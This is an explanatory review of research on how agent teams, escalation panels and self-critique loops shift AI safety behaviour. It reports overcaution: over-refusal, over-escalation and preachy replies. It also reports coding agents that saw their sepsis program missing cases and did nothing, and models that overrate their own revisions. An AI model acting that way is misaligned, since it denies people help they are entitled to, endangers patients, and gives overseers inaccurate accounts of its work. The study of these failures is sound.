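In one task, the agents built a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so it could not meet both targets. In the team version, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another.

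The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents than for programs built by a single one. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

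To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any tried to fix the problem. Teams tested less, noticed less and, when they did notice, were less likely to act. Some agents said the problem was someone else's to fix or didn't need fixing, and others ignored it.

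The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The third column gives the share of the sepsis improvement that differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically explain.

| Change | Sepsis (points) | Share explained | News (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
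| Manager writes a safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The safety lead, who had authority to change any part of the program, closed the gap on the sepsis task but had almost no effect on the news task. Only the combination of lead and specification helped fairly reliably on both. The group chat helped some models and not others. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

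Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis task but a weak one for the news task, where the three behaviors accounted for only 16% of the difference between teams and single agents. Even the 84% figure calls for some caution, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviors. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each program's final results, which could have influenced its labels.

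Most coders on these teams never looked at what the whole program did, so they had no judgment of its danger to change. This differs from opinion drift in a debate, where each agent judges the danger and then changes its judgment after reading the others'. It also differs from the original account of the risky shift, which concerns people who know the odds. Some agents noticed the harm but did nothing about it, which is closer to that account.

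The change in the sepsis programs looks mainly like a threshold shift. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the programs as lying along a single line from safe and expensive to risky and cheap, which is the pattern different thresholds would produce. A program's false alarm rate can be calculated from its cost. For example, a program with an average cost of $2,250 must be treating 50 of the 100 test patients, so if it catches 27 of the 28 with sepsis, it is also treating 23 of the 72 without it. Reporting that rate for each type of team would show whether the teams' programs were also worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

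The shift was clearly excessive if we weigh the consequences of each error. A missed case is fatal, and a needless treatment costs an extra $3,500. If we value a life at only $1 million, the program should treat a patient even when the evidence is 100 times more likely to come from someone without sepsis.

The single agent was also a fairly low standard for comparison. With Mythos Preview, adding the lead and the specification raised the team's detection rate by 84 percentage points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the ordinary team must have caught at most 16% of cases on average, and the single agent at most 75%, compared with a goal of 95%.

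### When asking a human is the mistake

Handing a decision to a human can be wrong, even when it looks like the safest choice. If a supervisor asks an assistant to falsify a maintenance record, for example, the assistant should refuse, and escalating the request only delays the refusal. Escalating a routine request wastes time that may matter in an emergency.

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested this with 600 scenarios based on real reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management, each in four wordings. The right answer was to cooperate in a third of cases, refuse in a third and escalate in a third. Eight models answered alone and then as a panel. On the panel, one specialist looked for broken rules, one for hidden harm and one for a need for oversight. If they disagreed, they read one another's judgments and could revise their own. A final agent then decided.

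Over-escalation is the share of cases that the model escalated when it should have cooperated or refused.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, panel | Over-escalation alone | Over-escalation, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 67% | 5% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 55% | 7% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60% | 48% | 6% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 63% | 57% | 4% | 46% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 60% | 7% | 42% |
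| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 53% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

On average, over-escalation rose from 3.8% to 28.3%, while accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. The two models that became more accurate had been much too willing to cooperate when deciding alone, since fewer than half of their decisions to cooperate were right. The panel helped them by making them stricter, but it also made models that had been fairly well balanced stricter, which made them less accurate. All eight models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

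This looks more like a lower threshold for escalating than a change in how well the panels can tell which cases need a human. The extra wrong escalations amount to about 16% of all cases, but accuracy fell by less than 4 points. The panels must already have been getting some of those cases wrong, and they probably also escalated more of the cases that did need a human. The benchmark has the right mix of cases to test this, but the test also needs the rate of correct escalations, which the published averages don't include.

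Over-escalation changed little in three of the models when Sheshanarayana and Magar removed the second round, in which specialists read one another's judgments, so the exchange of views was not the main cause. The rate rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-4 and fell by less than half a point for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the oversight specialist had a much larger effect on Phi-4, where over-escalation fell from 42% to 23%, and on Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from 8% to 1%.

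The questions seem to matter a great deal. Average over-escalation was 15.8% when a single specialist considered rules, hidden harm and oversight together, so about half of the increase occurred without disagreement between specialists. Sheshanarayana and Magar acknowledge that all three roles look for risks, and no specialist had the job of explaining why the request might be fine.

Much of the rest came from how the final agent weighed the specialists' advice. When only one specialist recommended escalating, Mistral Small followed that advice 69.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% when only one recommended cooperating. The pattern varied by model, with Qwen2.5 7B following a lone recommendation to refuse 89.6% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B following a lone recommendation to cooperate 80.5% of the time. Replacing the final agent with a simple majority vote on the same specialist advice reduced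 over-escalation for most models.

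## Repeated self-critique by a single model

A model that criticises its own answers has no majority to join or partner to outdo, so ordinary social comparison can't change its position. It can still generate new arguments, and a one-sided question affects which ones it finds. In *DiscernBench*, a single specialist told to look only for risks escalated too often. Self-refinement can ask the same model a similarly one-sided question in every round.

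The proof in *Debate or Vote* predicts no drift on average when a model only rereads its own answers. This proof assumes that nothing in the procedure favors one answer over another, and prompting the model to identify only what is harmful about a reply violates that assumption.

### Why the question sets the direction

Suppose a model answers harmless requests well and is then prompted to critique its answers only for harm. In each round, it wrongly finds fault with 10% of the good answers and cuts something useful from them. No later prompt leads it to put the material back. If the rounds are independent, 34% of the good answers will have lost something after four rounds and 65% after ten. If the model is also prompted to check for missing help, and repairs 40% of the damaged answers each round, the damaged share levels off at 20%.

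These numbers are invented, and real losses would probably grow more slowly, because a model that finds no fault with an answer in one round is likely to find none in the next. But if the harm prompt is the only one used, the share of damaged answers cannot fall.

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested how a model responds when its instructions switch between moral and immoral. They asked Zephyr-7B, a small 2023 model, to produce less toxic text over ten rounds, with a fresh instruction each time, and measured how closely its internal activity matched a pattern associated with non-toxic text. Moral instructions moved the activity toward that pattern, while immoral ones left it further from the pattern than ordinary prompts did. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral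 sequence, the activity immediately moved much further from the pattern, so the earlier moral rounds gave little protection.

The effect of repeating an instruction leveled off. The toxicity of the text settled within about six rounds on average. Performance on multiple-choice questions about social bias and on detecting harmful prompts peaked after the first round and stayed there. The internal measurements come from one small model, so they are better evidence that an instruction's wording can set the direction of change than of how strongly wording affects current models.

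A neutral request to reflect can improve judgments slightly. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), seven small models judged whether characters in short stories followed the etiquette of one of 75 countries. Each model then explained its decision and decided again. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.5% for Gemma-2 and by less for the other six. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models became stricter or more lenient about breaches of etiquette.

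### Harmlessness and helpfulness after each revision

The clearest round-by-round evidence comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a method that the AI company Anthropic developed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies, plus many more that a model had generated in the same style. In one example, the user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to critique its reply by explaining how it was harmful, and to revise the reply to remove the harm. The revised reply advises against the break-in.

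The researchers repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time randomly choosing one of sixteen pairs of critique and revision instructions. They then trained a new model on the revised replies and ordinary helpful ones.

Three models scored the revisions, each trained on people's choices between pairs of replies: one on choices about harmlessness, one on choices about helpfulness, and one on both. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, and the helpfulness score fell. The combined score also rose, so by that standard the gain in harmlessness outweighed the loss of helpfulness.

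Some of the fall in helpfulness is what the designers wanted. All the prompts in this test came from attempts to provoke harm, and a score based only on helpfulness will favor the reply that explains how to get into the wifi. Showing that the loop makes a model too cautious would require putting harmless requests through the same four revisions.

The later gains are also less certain than the first. Bai and colleagues warn that their scoring models become less reliable at high scores. When they read the replies themselves, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and later revisions made only minor improvements.

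The researchers also tried skipping the critique and asking directly for a harmless rewrite. This worked less well for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were generally safer than its original replies. Much of the shift toward safer replies must have come from the instruction to remove harm, whether or not the model had correctly identified any.

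Those instructions were one-sided. Fifteen of the sixteen critique prompts concern harm, offense, illegality or unsuitability for children. The other is about whether the reply was thoughtful and empathetic. None covers whether the model withheld something it could reasonably have given the user. Some also assume the reply was at fault, such as the one calling for the strongest argument that it was harmful in some way.

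In one printed example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model's first reply gives tips. The first revision fixes this by condemning theft and suggesting food banks, but the critique prompts continue. The second critique calls the revised reply perfect, and the rewrite barely changes it. The third recommends stronger discouragement, so the model adds "Please do not commit a crime." The fourth says that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, and the model removes it. After the first round, the reply gets sterner and then softer depending on the instruction, but it never moves back toward explaining how to steal.

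### Preachy answers and their remedies

Excessive caution was easier to see in the second stage of the method, in which an AI judge compared pairs of replies according to written principles and the researchers used the judge's choices to train the assistant further. With too much of this training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its replies to hostile prompts. When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, the assistant rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

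Bai and colleagues made three changes. They rewrote some of the principles so that three of the sixteen included an instruction for the judge to avoid preachy, accusatory, condescending or overreactive replies. They used many principles rather than one. They also limited how strongly the judge could prefer a reply. When the judge reasoned step by step, it was almost certain of its choice, and training on those near-certain probabilities made the assistant's replies more extreme. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. The researchers assessed these changes mostly by reading the replies, so it is hard to say how much each one helped.

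Anthropic also changed its instructions to human raters. Its earlier assistant often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions, because raters choosing the more harmless reply had rewarded evasion. In the new comparisons, raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The new assistant was almost never evasive, but the comparison partly rewards it for meeting a standard that the earlier assistant, trained under different instructions, never learned to meet.

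This second stage is the closest the method comes to including a critic for helpfulness. The scoring model that guided training was trained on the AI judge's assessments of harm and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. It therefore rewarded the assistant for being helpful, but the critique loop still didn't check for lost helpfulness. A direct test would compare loops that use only a harm prompt, only a helpfulness prompt, or the two in alternation, on both hazardous and harmless requests.

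### Over-refusal in later work

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* lists Constitutional AI among the training methods that have made models much more resistant to harmful requests, and notes that stronger safety training can also make models refuse harmless ones. There is less evidence that critique and revision in particular cause these refusals.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of the method on Llama 3-8B, a small model from 2024, with GPT-4o as the judge. The share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, which Zhang attributes to the model declining toxic questions.

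Damaged training text could also account for much of the loss on MT-Bench. Many of the revised replies used for training contained repeated emojis, and the finished model sometimes ended a reply with an endless series of cheerful goodbyes. Most of the loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score fell by a point, compared with 0.2 in the first. Zhang also tested the model only after both training stages, so the figures don't isolate the effect of self-critique.

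One of Zhang's examples is better evidence of how over-refusal can arise. A user asks which bank robbers were the most effective and got away with it. The model lists historical robbers, beginning with John Dillinger. When it critiques its reply, it finds nothing offensive there but objects that the question hints at admiration for criminals. It then replaces the list with a lecture on the seriousness of crime. In the second stage, the judge chooses a flat refusal over a reply that warns against celebrating robbers. The question was fairly innocent, but neither stage rewarded answering it.

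A harm critique can also fail to make a model more cautious. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested small models whose refusal behavior had been weakened. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often overlooked the harm in their own replies, although they did fairly well on a separate test of safety knowledge. Llama-3.1 often noticed the harm but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content. A version of DeepSeek R1 built on Llama did best and removed all the harmful content in several categories.

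*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) likewise found that models appended more acceptable text without recognizing the immoral statements already in their replies. Anyone measuring drift by tone would count such a reply as more cautious, even though it helps a dangerous user just as much. Model size may partly explain these failures. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found that models became able to avoid harmful outputs when instructed to at about 22 billion parameters, though Zephyr's results show that smaller models can respond to such instructions too.

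*Think Before Refusal* (2025) instead uses reflection on safety to reduce false refusals. In one version of the method, GPT-4 rewrites example replies so that a short reflection comes before the answer. The examples still include refusals, such as one to a user who wants to kill a neighbor's dog, but these refusals give a reason first.

### When a model argues against itself

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested a different kind of one-sided criticism on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, using 327 questions with checkable answers. After each answer, they used a separate prompt to make the same model argue against it, even if it seemed correct. The model then judged whether the counter-argument was right and answered again. In one test, they repeated the challenge for three rounds, each time against the model's current answer.

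| Model | First answer correct | After one challenge | After two | After three | Correct after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2% | 60.0% | 63.1% | 61.7% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 40.0% | 32.0% | 23.9% | 21.0% | 6.5% |

Both models would have been more accurate if they had kept their first answers. Gemma kept getting worse, while Qwen's accuracy hardly changed after the first challenge. But Qwen was right about 60% of the time in any given round and right in all three only half the time, so it was evidently abandoning some correct answers and recovering others. A safety system that behaved like this could have a steady refusal rate even though its decisions for the same user changed between rounds.

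By contrast, a plain request to review the answer left it unchanged in 95% of 2,616 trials, which suggests that criticism changes a model's answers more than repetition does. But the plain review came after the model had already read its counter-argument and answered again. Its first answer might have been less stable, as GPT-4o's answers were when Hao and colleagues asked it to reconsider questions on which it was inconsistent. In another of Abbasloo and Cheng's tests, a plain review lowered Gemma's accuracy by 4 to 5 points, so repetition can evidently change answers too. A better experiment would give copies of the same first answer either a plain review or a counter-argument.

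When a model argues against its own answer to a safety question, the counter-argument favors complying if the model refused and refusing if it complied. A model that gives way too easily will therefore sometimes comply when it should refuse and sometimes refuse when it should comply. Critiquing answers for harm instead favors caution, because there is usually more harm to find in a permissive answer than in a refusal. This is consistent with *RedDebate*, where self-critique produced safer answers.

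Abbasloo and Cheng also trained the models to handle challenges better by rewarding them for correct final answers and for correctly judging the counter-argument. To measure the change, we can count giving way to a correct challenge as a hit and to a wrong one as a false alarm. The figures below cover challenges from the model itself and from sixteen other models.

| Model | Gave way to a correct challenge | Gave way to a wrong challenge | d′ | c |
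|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.1% | 46.7% | 1.08 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 53.3% | 11.1% | 1.30 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 93.2% | 74.9% | 0.82 | −1.08 |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained | 55.4% | 10.5% | 1.39 | 0.56 |

Training made the models, particularly Gemma, better at telling good objections from bad ones, but its larger effect was to make them much less likely to give way, including when they should have. These figures are approximate because each model faced challenges to its own first answers. When the researchers gave every model the same answers and challenges, the trained versions were still better at telling the objections apart, so the improvement didn't come only from giving way less often.

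### Preferring its own revisions

A self-critique loop also depends on the model correctly judging whether a revision is an improvement. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores for their own work with outside scores, and defined self-bias as the average amount by which the models' own scores were higher. In one test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini translated sentences from Yoruba into English and revised the translations ten times. Scores ran from −25 to 0 (a perfect translation), and a graduate student scored 50 translations from each model before and after the revisions.

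| Model | Excess in its own score, first draft | After ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement, so the models were overestimating their progress. One sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4's first draft described healthy rats developing diabetes. Over two revisions, GPT-4 made small edits, such as changing "At this point" to "Presently", but kept the mistake. It raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

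Part of the increase comes from selection. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which favors drafts that the model happens to overrate. If eleven drafts are equally good and the model's scores contain only random error, the highest score will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average. Selection can't explain the bias already present in the first drafts.

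Style also seems to matter. When Xu and colleagues had the models paraphrase another system's translations, quality fell but the models mistook the paraphrases for improvements. Repeated revision also made the models' own translations more fluent, according to an automatic measure. But fluency is a poor guide to safety, because a revision can read better even if it replaces a plain answer with a less useful lecture or leaves dangerous instructions just as dangerous.

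Self-bias doesn't in itself favor caution or permissiveness. If a harm prompt pushes replies toward caution, self-bias could lead the model to accept each new version as better and miss what the revision lost. If the first reply was dangerous, the same bias could lead the model to approve it unchanged. Xu and colleagues studied translation, word coverage and mathematics, so the effect may not be equally large for safety decisions.

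Larger models were less affected. Self-bias leveled off after the fifth revision in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but kept growing in the smaller versions. Accurate outside feedback helped more directly. When GPT-4 received the location and severity of its errors from a separate program, it corrected the sentence about the mice in two revisions. That program could compare each draft with a correct translation, but there is seldom a comparable reference for deciding whether a borderline request deserves an answer.
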